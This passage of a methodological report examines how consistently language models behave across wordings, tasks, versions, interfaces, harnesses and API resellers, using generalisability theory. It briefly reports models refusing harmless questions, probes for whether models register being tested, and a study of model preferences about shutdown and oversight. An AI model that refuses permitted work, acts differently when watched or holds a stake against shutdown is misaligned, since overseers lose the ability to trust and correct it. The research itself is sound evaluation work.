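On the sycophancy items, map-reduce changed the pooled score by only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. Opus went from first to third of the five models.

The opposite changes may depend on what the models wrote into their sub-questions. Each sycophancy item describes a user with opinions. When Opus broke up an item, it repeated the user's politics, values or opinions in 50% of cases, and Llama did so in 26%. Opus gave a non-sycophantic answer in 19% of cases when it repeated them and 46% when it didn't. For Llama, the figures were 12% and 36%. When the sub-questions leave out the user's opinions, the workers see no opinion to agree with. Gringras presents this only as an association, because the items on which a model repeats opinions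 may differ in other ways.

Individual answers change more than the averages. On a control set of 500 factual questions about AI, 30.9% of answers switched between right and wrong under map-reduce, although accuracy fell by only 0.8 points. Each model answered each question once per arrangement, so the study doesn't show how many of these answers would have changed between two direct runs.

### Why the scaffold explains so little variance

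Gringras attributes 0.5% of the variance in outcomes to the scaffold and 15.1% to the benchmark. The scaffold figure roughly follows from the four overall scores, whose variance is about 0.0009. A yes/no outcome with an average of *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), or about 0.19 here, and dividing the first variance by the second gives a little under 0.5%.

A share of variance calculated this way is small even when the effect is large, because single yes/no answers vary so much. If half of all answers came from a scaffold with a 90% success rate and half from one with 70%, the choice of scaffold would explain only 6% of the variance. Here, three of the four averages are also almost the same, and the averaging has cancelled out the opposite changes in Opus and Llama.

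The 15.1% mostly reflects differences in how strict the benchmarks are. With direct prompting, the models averaged 91% on BBQ and 34% on the sycophancy items. Those differences don't affect the shop's decision, which is what scaffold to use with one model. DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst scaffold.

### Reading a coefficient of 0.251

Gringras also calculated a generalisability coefficient, the share of variance in the models' overall safety scores that would survive a change of scaffolds and benchmarks. With four of each, the standard formula is

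G = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₛ/4 + σ²ₘᵦ/4 + σ²ₘₛᵦ/16)

Here σ²ₘ is the variance between the models' general levels of safety. The other terms measure how much the differences between models change with the scaffold (*s*), the benchmark (*b*) and the combination of the two. Averaging over more scaffolds and benchmarks makes these terms smaller.

The estimate of G is 0.251, and that of σ²ₘ is about 0.00069, a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. The remaining terms must add up to about 0.0021, a standard deviation of 4.5 points. On these estimates, the gap between two models' overall scores depends more on which benchmarks and scaffolds the tester used than on how safe the models generally are.

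However, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.879, so the overall score could be anything from useless to a good guide for predicting which model is safer under other conditions. The interval is wide because only five models had complete data. Leaving out the sycophancy items raises the estimate to 0.58, while including records that Gringras had excluded lowers it to 0. The result supports Gringras's advice not to base a release decision on one overall score, but it doesn't show that safety fails to generalise.

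The coefficient also does not measure cross-interface consistency, because it combines variation across scaffolds with variation across benchmarks. The interaction between model and benchmark accounts for about 59% of the random variance, so the low estimate reflects inconsistency across tasks more than inconsistency across scaffolds.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A scaffold used for testing is often called a harness, and it can account for most of a score. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, describes ARC-AGI-3 as a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, whose rules and goals an agent has to work out by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives two scores for the same model in September 2026.

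| Harness | What carries over between calls | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that the model chooses to keep | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | The model's hidden reasoning, with long conversations compacted | 99.9% | $19,000 |

The two runs also used different amounts of reasoning. But according to TNW's news article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its score in the standard harness at maximum effort. When Astra solved a game in both harnesses at the same effort setting, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, perhaps because the model didn't have to work out the same things again.

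Neither score measures the model alone. The weights retain nothing between calls, so in a long game some software has to select what the next call receives. The standard harness applies the same rule to every provider's model, which makes it better for comparing models, but that rule can suit some models more than others. If a provider designed its model to build on earlier reasoning, a harness that discards the reasoning tests the model under conditions that customers may never use. The adapter better indicates what those customers can expect, if their own software also keeps the reasoning.

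Comparing scores from different harnesses can be misleading. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Astra's score as 99.9%. TNW points out that news reports, including its own, compared this with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the standard harness. Astra scores 62.7% on that harness. Sol also does better on a different harness, one with retained reasoning and compaction enabled, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Tripling 7.8% would give about 23%, still far below 62.7%, so Astra's lead over Sol appears to hold even though both models' scores depend on the harness.

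### Twenty resellers against the official APIs

A relay is a company that resells access to other companies' models through its own API, often at a lower price. Because the relay reads each request before passing it on, it can add instructions, change settings or use another model, and the customer sees only the response.

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the official version usually answered correctly and at least two of three cheaper models usually missed. They asked each question five times through each relay and five times through the official API, then compared the shares of correct answers. They flagged a relay if the difference was statistically reliable, or if it was at least 20 percentage points and the evidence was somewhat weaker.

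The first round flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. The difference between the price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the sample wasn't random. Some accuracy gaps were very large. One relay's "Opus 5" answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official model.

Four relays also returned tool calls, 30 in all, although the requests had explicitly disabled tools. The official APIs never did this. An agent that carries out every call it receives would have acted on them. But Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 replies to requests about code and software setup.

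### What changed after two weeks

Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later for 35 of the 36 combinations of relay and model, with fresh answers from the official APIs. They flagged nine combinations in both rounds, five only in the first, and two only in the second. They flagged the other 19 in neither round. The two rounds agree for 80% of the combinations, with a kappa of about 0.57.

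Some of the seven changes are probably noise. Three of the five lost flags were based on gaps of less than 9 points, and one change disappears if both rounds use the same statistical correction. Wu and colleagues didn't run a dedicated retest of the official APIs against themselves, so it's unknown how many flags would change even if the relay stayed the same. But several shifts were too large to dismiss as noise. The gaps below are official accuracy minus relay accuracy, in percentage points.

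| Relay and model | First round | Retest | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| R20, Opus 5 | 59 | 58 | |
| R11, Opus 5 | 57 | 28 | |
| R10, Opus 5 | 19 | 20 | Replies mention disabled tools; about 59,500 extra input tokens |
| R17, Astra | 24 | 3 | The same relay's Opus 5 gap stayed at about 25 |
| R08, Astra | 18 | 1 | About 4,200 extra input tokens on retest |
| R02, Astra | −2 | 25 | Some answers out of date |
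| R12, Opus 5 | 2 | 21 | 29 of 135 replies refused harmless questions |

A customer who checked R02 in the first round would have found nothing wrong. R17's results for Astra and Opus 5 changed separately, so one model's result at a relay isn't a reliable guide to another's.

### An altered model or a different one

A relay can lower accuracy by changing the model's input or by sending the request to a different model. If it adds a system prompt, the model is still Opus 5, and the drop in accuracy is a failure of cross-interface consistency. If it substitutes a cheaper model, the answers aren't evidence about Opus 5. As with chat products, the customer sees only the combined result of the model and the relay's changes.

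R10 looks like a case of alteration. Its replies read as if they came through a coding tool, and it reported about 59,500 more input tokens than the official API did for the same requests. A long added prompt would explain both. Added text can reduce accuracy. In an early pilot by Wu and colleagues, Opus 5 answered 6 of 40 questions correctly when the prompt included an instruction to refuse questions it couldn't answer, and 20 of 40 without it.

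R02 looks more like substitution. On retest, some of its "Astra" replies stated that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, while other replies to the same questions were correct. Wu and colleagues think part of the traffic may have gone to a model with older knowledge. Even this evidence isn't conclusive, because a wrapper that put an old date into some requests might produce similar mistakes.

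Token counts are weak evidence because the relay reports them itself. For one Astra question, three relays reported about 4,400 input tokens, while the official API reported 36. They may have added a prompt or counted tokens differently. R08 reported a similar surplus on the retest, when its Astra answers were as accurate as the official ones, so any added text did not visibly reduce accuracy there.

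A relay that the test doesn't flag may still be using another model. Wu and colleagues simulated this by mixing official Astra answers with answers from the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. The test flagged only 4% of simulations when Luna supplied a quarter of the answers, and 78% when it supplied half. These rates are probably optimistic, because the researchers had used Luna's answers to help choose the questions.

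A customer who suspects an added prompt can send similar text through the official API. If accuracy drops by the same amount, the added prompt is enough to explain the gap. If it doesn't, the relay may have used another model, or the customer may have guessed the wrong text. Hosting can also affect a model's replies. Leshin and colleagues could identify an open model's host from its replies alone, although every host offered the model under the same name.

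Substitution can affect research as well as customers. Gringras had to discard 2,000 sycophancy answers because they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, which is why the table above has a gap. The study of delusional conversations with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 used the API through a reseller, so its API figures strictly describe what the reseller delivered.

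## Why repeating one prompt overstates the other kinds

A shop that sends the day-34 refund request in 20 new sessions and gets 20 approvals has good evidence of fresh-start consistency for that prompt. But that result usually overstates how consistent the system will be when customers use other words, ask for other things, write next June or go through the app, for reasons that have more to do with arithmetic than with language models.

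### The premises

The argument has three premises:

1. Repeating one prompt in new sessions samples only the variation that remains when the wording, task, version and interface stay the same.
2. Changing these facets also changes the probability of approval.
3. Under given conditions, sessions are independent, so one decision has no influence on the next.

If all three hold, two answers agree more often, on average, when the conditions are fixed than when they vary.

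By definition, single-prompt repeatability measures only the noise from sampling. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) applies this point to models that grade written responses. Regrading the same responses with one fixed prompt doesn't measure how much the grades vary with the wording of the instructions, which differs from user to user. Reporting that repeatability as the grader's reliability therefore misdescribes what was measured.

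Both the interface and the wording of a prompt can change the probability of a decision. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, cleared both sides of a dispute twice as often in the chat product as through the API. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. Overall accuracy usually changed little, but many individual answers switched between right and wrong, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23%.

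The third premise is reasonable for new sessions but fails within a single session.

### Twice the variance

The size of the overstatement follows from a short calculation. Take one facet, such as wording, and let *p* be the probability of approval for a given wording. Across all wordings, *p* has an average of *μ* and a variance of Var(*p*). Two sessions with the same wording agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals 1 − 2*p* + 2*p*². Averaged over wordings, this is

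A(same wording) = 1 − 2*μ* + 2 · mean(*p*²)

If each session instead gets its own randomly drawn wording, each approves with probability *μ*, so

A(own wordings) = 1 − 2*μ* + 2*μ*²

The difference is

A(same wording) − A(own wordings) = 2 · (mean(*p*²) − *μ*²) = 2 × Var(*p*)

A variance can't be negative, so agreement on one wording is, on average, at least as high as agreement across wordings. The two are equal only if every wording has the same *p*. Nothing in the derivation is specific to wording, so it also covers tasks, versions and interfaces. (With more than two possible decisions, the difference is the sum of the variances of their probabilities. For a yes/no decision those two variances are equal, which is where the 2 comes from.)

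The loss of (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² from rewording a refund request is the two-wording case of the same result. It is twice 2 × Var(*p*) because the sessions being compared always have different wordings, whereas two independent draws pick the same wording half the time.

Suppose that half of all proper wordings of the hospital customer's request get approval with probability 0.98 and the other half with probability 0.02. The variance of *p* is 0.48², or 0.23, so agreement drops by twice that, or 46 percentage points, when the wording varies.

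| Outcome, averaged over wordings | Same wording every time | A new wording every time |
|---|---|---|
| Two sessions agree | 96% | 50% |
| Five sessions all approve | 45% | 3% |
| At least one of five sessions approves | 55% | 97% |

Two customers almost always get the same decision if they send identical messages, but no more than half the time if they tell the same story in their own words. The last row matters in practice because a customer who resends one message in five new chats has a 55% chance of at least one approval, and rewording it each time raises her chance to 97%.

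### What one wording cannot reveal

A tester who picks a wording with *p* = 0.98 will see about 980 approvals in 1,000 sessions. She would see the same if the model approved every wording with probability 0.98, because her results depend only on the *p* of the wording she used. Yet Var(*p*) is 0.23 in the first case and 0 in the second. Another 1,000 sessions would improve her estimate of that one *p*, but to estimate a variance she needs values of *p* from at least two wordings.

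A few more wordings would help a great deal in this example. If she drew two at random, both would come from the same half 50% of the time. If she drew five, all five would come from the same half about 6% of the time. Smaller differences take more wordings to measure. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* warns that with three wordings, estimates of the wording effect vary widely from study to study.

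Extra data of the wrong kind can make a tester's conclusions worse. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had models judge pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies. The target was the average result over three judges and five wordings of the judging prompt. With 100 comparisons, 95% confidence intervals based on one judge and one wording contained the target about as often as they should. With 2,000 comparisons, they contained it only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for that judge and wording.

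A benchmark's own wording may also give unusual results. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared benchmark questions with paraphrases that two models had checked for equivalence. For the median model, the original wording gave the opposite result to most of the tested wordings on 15.3% of questions in TruthfulQA and 11.3% in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

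### Repeats compared with rewordings

Faghih and colleagues tested this overstatement directly in the same study. Four models answered 402 questions on facts, common misconceptions and school mathematics. Each question had seven equivalent wordings, and the models answered each wording five times at a temperature of 0.7. The researchers then compared how often one of two answers to a question was right and the other wrong when the wording was the same and when it was different.

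Different wordings produced more disagreement than repeats of one prompt in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 6.6% for repeats and 17.2% for rewordings. The difference of 10.6 percentage points is the average of (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² over pairs of wordings, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances of a correct answer under each wording. Its square root, about 0.33, is a typical difference between *p*₁ and *p*₂, although a minority of questions with large differences may account for most of it.

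The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model answered only about 1% correctly. When *μ* is 0.01, 2 × Var(*p*) can't exceed 2 percentage points, so any difference had to be small.

Using five different wordings for five attempts, instead of repeating one wording, raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points. It lowered the chance of five successes by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Both changes match the direction of those in the refund table. At temperature 0, repeated runs of one wording differed in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, compared with up to 16.4% for different wordings.

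All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and two of them are small. GPT-4.1-mini, one of the four, also wrote the rewordings, so the gap could be larger or smaller for messages from real customers. The experiment scored answers as right or wrong, which leaves out decisions like the day-34 refund.

### Several facets at once

A shop that changes its wording, tasks, model version and interface needs a method that accounts for all four together. Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser, Harinder Nanda and Nageswari Rajaratnam set out such a method, generalisability theory, in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). Classical test theory treats measurement error as a single quantity, while generalisability theory divides it among sources such as raters, test items and occasions, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025)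 explains. The generalisability coefficient, which Gringras estimated at 0.251 for overall safety scores, comes from this theory.

In this example, the shop scores many models for leniency and knows how much each source contributes to the differences between them. The variances below are invented.

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Model: general leniency under all conditions | 1 |
| Model by wording | 2 |
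| Model by task | 3 |
| Model by version | 1 |
| Model by interface | 1 |
| Residual: variation between sessions | 0.5 |

"Model by wording" measures how far the differences between models change with the wording. (A "model" here is a product line whose snapshot can change, since otherwise it would have no versions.)

The shop runs one prompt 20 times with each model and averages the results, which cuts the residual variance to 0.5/20, or 0.025. If it repeats the exercise with the same prompt, version and interface, every other source contributes exactly what it did before. The apparent reliability is

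(1 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 1) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 0.025) = 0.997

But if the next set of scores comes from another wording, task, version and interface, only the models' general leniency carries over:

1 / (1 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 0.025) = 0.125

Twenty repeats of one prompt therefore appear 99.7% reliable, although only an eighth of the variance would remain if all four facets changed. Both calculations are correct, but the shop has to choose the one that fits its plans.

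| What changes next time | Variance that survives | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Only the session | 8 | 0.997 |
| Version | 7 | 0.872 |
| Interface | 7 | 0.872 |
| Wording | 6 | 0.748 |
| Task, and therefore also wording | 3 | 0.374 |
| Wording, task, version and interface | 1 | 0.125 |

Repeating the prompt more times barely raises the coefficient for a change of all four facets, from 0.118 with a single session per model to 0.125 with an unlimited number. If the shop spent its 20 sessions on 20 different tasks, each worded differently, the coefficient would rise to 0.31, even without testing another version or interface.

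Using the wrong coefficient also distorts predictions. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) restates a rule from psychology that, because of measurement error, a score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. A shop that believes its scores are 99.7% reliable will expect them to correlate almost perfectly with general leniency, but the true correlation is about 0.35.

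These coefficients describe differences between models and ignore shifts that all models share. Anyone who needs a model's absolute level and not just its ranking, for example to set a refund budget, has to use a stricter coefficient that also counts those shifts.

The inequality also holds for tests of people. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026) points out that reliability calculated for a fixed set of test items is an upper limit on reliability for new items. In one case it cites, ignoring an interaction with the items inflated reliability by a median of only 0.04. The gap is much larger in the invented example because the interactions there are much larger than the differences between models.

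Real estimates for language models can be low too. *Measured or Real?* (2026) examined how well a test measures which school science questions are hard for a given model, using 32 combinations of wording, option order and number of worked examples. For each of the 15 models, the reliability of a single combination was at most 0.65. The reliability of the average over all 32 was at least 0.85 for every model that did better than guessing. A reliability of 0.85 for the average of 32 combinations corresponds to only 0.15 for one, by the averaging formula that supported Epstein's reply to Mischel.

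Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found an even lower value in a different kind of measurement. Some researchers try to detect from a model's internal activations whether it registers that it is being tested, by contrasting prompts that announce a test with prompts that don't. Each study chooses its own wording for both. Noël tried 36 combinations of wording on four models from the Qwen2.5 family. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in their scores, and the coefficient for the usual design, which uses one combination, was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. Four models are too few to estimate precisely how much models differ, though the difference between adding items and adding wordings is very large.

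### Five ways to ask what a model prefers

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) provides a full set of real variances. In August 2026, Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, loss of memory between conversations and human oversight. Hung used five instruments (prompt formats for eliciting a preference) and repeated each one five times per outcome.

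| Instrument | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | Choose between two described states |
| Numerical ramp | Collect points until the attached cost, graded in numbers, is too high |
| Verbal ramp | The same, with the cost graded in words |
| Exchange rate | State how much of one outcome is worth how much of another |
| Self-prediction | Predict a choice that it is about to make |

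The scores have different units, so Hung put them on a common scale before dividing up the variance. The part of interest is how the models differ in ranking the 15 outcomes. Differences that stayed the same whatever the instrument had a variance of 0.028, and differences that changed with the instrument had a variance of 0.196. The instrument therefore accounts for 87.6% of the variance that distinguishes one model's preferences from another's. The residual variance between repeats was 0.328. With five instruments and five repeats, the generalisability coefficient is

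0.028 / (0.028 + 0.196/5 + 0.328/25) = 0.348

The same variances show what would happen to a researcher who had only one instrument.

| Repeats with one instrument | Apparent reliability, same instrument again | Coefficient for a new instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.12 |

The first few repeats are useful because the residual is a larger share of the variance here than in the invented example. After that, more repeats mostly make the instrument look better. Hung projects that reaching a coefficient of 0.80 would take about 38 instruments with five repeats each, although this extrapolates a long way from five instruments.

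Noise alone can make instruments seem to disagree, so the 87.6% figure should be compared with a baseline. Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which the instrument had no effect. The estimated share of variance due to the instrument still averaged 28%, but it never exceeded 44%. Leaving out any one instrument or model from the real data gave estimates between 78% and 93%, so no single instrument or model accounts for the result.

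The coefficient varied by outcome. For human oversight it was 0.89, so the differences between models on that outcome largely persisted when the instrument changed. For four outcomes, including weight deletion and the ability to leave a distressing conversation, it was 0. The five instruments detected no stable difference between models on those four outcomes, but this doesn't establish that models are indifferent to them.

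The largest limitation is that three of the eight models are missing from these estimates. The analysis needed a score for every combination, and Hermes 3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Llama 3.1 70B lacked some. Hermes often gave malformed or cut-off answers. Claude refused 18.4% of the requests, and every exchange rate Hung could score from its answers was exactly zero, so there was no ranking of outcomes to analyse. A model that answers one instrument and refuses another is inconsistent across instruments, so excluding such models may make the data look more consistent than the full set would.

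Hung's instruments also differ in task as well as wording. For example, one involves choosing between two states and another involves naming an exchange rate. Each instrument had one fixed wording, so the study is better evidence about consistency across tasks than about rewording. Some of the instruments were similar to each other. Averaged over models, the outcome scores from forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, but those from forced choice and the numerical ramp correlated at only 0.01. A researcher who added a second instrument of the same type could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation.

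The common scale removes each model's general level, so the study can't show whether one model is more accepting of these outcomes overall. All the requests went through one reseller, almost all in a single run of under two hours, so the study also provides no information about versions or interfaces.

### A borderline prompt can understate

The 2 × Var(*p*) result is an average over wordings, but repeating a single wording can understate the agreement between customers. This happens whenever that wording's approval rate is closer to 50% than the average rate is. Suppose nine wordings in ten have *p* = 0.98 and the tenth has *p* = 0.5. A tester who uses only the tenth will find 50% agreement, while two customers with randomly chosen wordings agree 87% of the time.

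An update can have the same effect. If the model approves a request with probability 0.6 in January and 0.98 in June, two January sessions agree 52% of the time, but a January session and a June session agree 60% of the time. The January test understates temporal stability because the June version answers more consistently.

The choice of prompts therefore affects the measured stability. Testers often choose borderline cases, such as the day-34 refund, because clear ones are uninformative. Repeating borderline prompts may well understate stability across ordinary requests. A tester who drops prompts with unstable answers to get a cleaner benchmark, however, makes the overstatement worse.

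However, repeating one prompt can overstate the other kinds of stability even when the repeats often disagree. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes between 10.6% and 33.7% of the variance in creative work to differences between repeats of one prompt by one model. This noise lowers agreement both within one wording and across wordings, but the average difference between the two is still 2 × Var(*p*).

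Banerjee and Raichura scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet higher across tasks than within them, but the two scores covered different sets of tasks, so this is not a counterexample either.

### Repeats that influence each other

Within one session, answers are no longer independent. If both answers have approval probability *p* and their correlation is *r*, they agree with probability 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). Compared with two new sessions in randomly drawn wordings, the average difference is then

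2 × Var(*p*) + 2*r* × mean of *p*(1 − *p*)

This assumes that *r* is the same for every wording. If the model tends to copy its earlier answer, as the coin-tossing copier does, *r* is positive and the overstatement grows. If it tends to reverse its answer, *r* is negative and can outweigh the first term, as it does for a model that tosses a coin and then always gives the opposite answer. We can therefore rely on the overstatement claim only for repeats in new sessions.

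A tester can't estimate Var(*p*) by putting rewordings into a single conversation. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku received five rewordings of a question one after another, each with a phrase such as "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong." If an answer changed, the cause could be the new wording, the earlier answers or the challenge. The design is still suitable for studying conversations.

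### Facets that hardly matter

If *p* is the same for every wording, Var(*p*) is 0 and repeating one wording doesn't overstate stability across wordings. Mikaelson and colleagues tested four current models on rewordings of a token gamble, and all but Claude Opus 5 came close to this. But low variance for one facet is little evidence of low variance for the others. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the three steady models, became more cautious when the stakes rose to millions of dollars.

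Average scores often change little with wording. Messing found that four wordings of the MMLU prompt gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and that wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark in which other models judge the answers, wording accounted for less than 0.5% and the choice of judge for 43.8%. A tester with a limited budget would gain more on that benchmark by adding judges than by adding wordings.

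These shares depend on which wordings the researcher includes. Messing excluded a fifth MMLU wording that didn't ask for a letter as the answer, because many of the responses were cut off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share for wording from 2.7% to 70%. The exclusion is reasonable if the aim is to compare parallel forms, but a developer who forgets to ask for a letter will still get cut-off responses.

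*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared 262 prompts with one paraphrase of each. It found no reliable shift in how often, overall, four models chose to put a scenario's subject first, but individual decisions can change even when the overall rate stays steady.

*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) instead compared individual labels. It tested three rewordings of the instructions, and a small Gemini model gave 84% to 89% of 1,000 tasks the same yes/no label as with the original wording. Some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs.

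### Variation that someone wants

The formula treats useful and useless variation alike. Suppose the shop's model approves refunds for unworn shoes with probability 0.98 and for opened medicine with probability 0.02. If each makes up half the requests, two sessions with the same request agree 96% of the time, and two with randomly drawn requests agree 50% of the time. The wording example gave the same figures, but here the shop wants the model to treat the two kinds of request differently.

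Overstating consistency therefore means predicting too much agreement, not overrating the model. Mikaelson and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the more a model's attitude to risk depends on context, the less well tests predict its behaviour in new settings. They suggest choosing a model with low sensitivity to context if predictability matters most, and one with high sensitivity if flexibility does. A shop that prefers the flexible model has to test shoes and medicine separately, because it can't predict what the model will do with medicine from 20 approvals for shoes.

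## A study design that separates the five kinds

A shop can test new wordings, other tasks, updates and a second interface with fewer answers in a single study than in separate ones, because the same answers can be used in several comparisons. For each kind of stability, the tester needs pairs of answers produced under conditions that differ only in the factor being tested.

### Answers, sessions and cells

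Suppose the tester picks six tasks, such as the late refund, a late fee and a warranty claim. She writes each in five wordings and sends them to two versions of the model through two interfaces. Each combination of task, wording, version and interface is a cell, so there are 6 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 120 cells. In each cell she opens 12 new sessions, and in each session she sends the request, waits for the decision and sends the same request again. This gives 1,440 sessions and 2,880 answers per model.

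Two facets are crossed if every level of one appears with every level of the other, as version and interface do here. Sessions are nested in cells, because each session has only one wording, task, version and interface. Answers are nested in sessions.

| Kind | Answers to compare |
|---|---|
| Within-session repeatability | The first and second answers in one session |
| Fresh-start consistency | First answers from two sessions in the same cell |
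| Rewording, the smallest step towards cross-task consistency | First answers from cells that differ only in wording |
| Cross-task consistency | First answers from cells with different tasks, for several models |
| Temporal stability | First answers from cells that differ only in version |
| Cross-interface consistency | First answers from cells that differ only in interface |

Only within-session repeatability uses the second answers, so asking twice doesn't affect the other comparisons.

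Fresh-start consistency is the baseline for measuring stability across wording, version and interface. Suppose the old version approves a request in nine of 12 sessions and the new one in six of 12. On the old version, 39 of the 66 possible pairs of sessions agree, and on the new one 30 of 66 do, an average rate of 0.52. Pairs with one session from each version agree half the time, so the update reduced agreement by about 0.02. Squaring the difference between the approval rates would give 0.06, which is too high because chance alone makes two small samples differ.

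Crossing also reveals changes that affect only some cells. If approvals fall from 90% to 70% in the chat product after an update but stay at 90% through the API, a tester who checked only the API would miss the change. A tester who compared the old version in the API with the new version in the chat product would see the drop but couldn't explain it.

Measuring cross-task consistency requires more than one model. If a model approves 95% of late refunds and 20% of warranty claims, it may be inconsistent, or the warranty claims may be weaker. The tester can send the same requests to several models and check whether the models that approve more refunds also approve more warranty claims.

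The order of the calls matters too. Hung ran every cell once before repeating any, so that running out of money would mean missing whole rounds rather than scattered calls. This order also spreads each cell's calls over the whole collection period, so a change in the service partway through affects all cells alike.

### What an outsider can cross

| Facet | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and task | Nested, unless wording means a style | A wording of the refund request can't also be a wording of a warranty claim, but both can be terse or formal |
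| Version and interface | Often only partly crossed | The API may offer the old snapshot after the chat product has dropped it |
| Account and interface | Nested | A chat account works only in the chat product |
| Date | Not repeatable | Nobody can go back to January for a forgotten cell |
| Hidden system prompt, routing, server load, snapshot behind a chat name | Not controlled | Only the provider can set them |

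If the chat product no longer offers the old version, 30 of the 120 cells are missing. The tester can still compare the versions through the API and compare the interfaces on the new version, but she can't tell whether the update changed the chat product more than the API.

She can at least vary or record the facets she can't control. For example, Wang and colleagues rotated their five trials across several accounts on each service, so that no result depended on a single account.

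### Confounds in the refund study

A provider might update its chat product on Monday and its API a week later. Sending requests to both within seconds of each other, as Wang and colleagues did, removes differences in date, but during that week the requests would still reach different snapshots. The tester should therefore compare the interfaces at least twice, some weeks apart. If a difference between them disappears once the API has the update, different weights probably caused it, but if it persists, the wrapper is the more likely cause.

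The tester should also switch memory off, use a fresh browser profile for each session, and check that nothing carries over between sessions. She can mention an invented word in one session and ask for it in the next. She can also compare pairs of sessions on the same account with pairs on different accounts. If pairs on the same account agree more often, something may be carrying over.

When a provider can switch a model name to new weights, the tester can also test a fixed snapshot as a control, on the same dates and through the same API. Suppose approvals fall from 90% to 75% between January and June under the changeable name, and from 90% to 85% for the snapshot. The five points that both lost probably come from the service or the tester's own software, and the other ten from the new weights. This assumes that any change in the service or software affected both models equally.

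*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, advises logging the model identifier, API endpoint and snapshot date for every call. The files of one of Żatuchin's own earlier datasets record neither the model version nor the temperature, which one manuscript gives as 0.3 and another as 0.7.

### A grader that changes

Simple software can read "approve" or "deny", but a tester who scores the tone of a reply will probably use another model as the grader, and the provider may update that model too. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer graders. In all five pairs, the newer grader scored the same essays differently, by up to 133 points on a scale of 1,000. The provider also withdrew one grader partway through the study.

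The best remedy is to save every answer and have one grader score January's and June's together. Adjusting the old scores can fail, because adding or subtracting points can't restore distinctions that a new grader no longer makes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that when Mistral Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as a grader of proposals, the new grader gave 93% of them the same score, and 59% of the top-30% selection changed.

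Regrading at the end is too late for a team that monitors its model continuously. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, keeps a fixed set of answers with human scores and has the current grader rescore them at regular intervals. Changes in the product can't affect these anchor answers, so a shift in their scores suggests that the grader has changed. In all 60 test runs with a real change of grader version, the method attributed the shift to the grader. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score raised a false alarm in 75% of data streams where nothing had changed. Sunkavalli found that 20 anchor essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts, while the smallest needed about 100.

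Using one grader throughout removes drift but not bias. A grader that gives higher scores to the chat product's style will do so in both January and June. Sunkavalli also found that averaging repeated gradings made scores steadier, but not as accurate as a second trained human's.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

Missing answers can distort a comparison if one condition produces more of them. In Hung's study, models gave usable answers to 92.3% of requests that graded a cost in words but only 71.9% of those that asked for an exchange rate. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports that one model declined a quarter of the items in a grading task, while another declined none of them. It also points out that rewording can change whether a model answers at all. Dropping refusals therefore removes part of the effect the tester is trying to measure.

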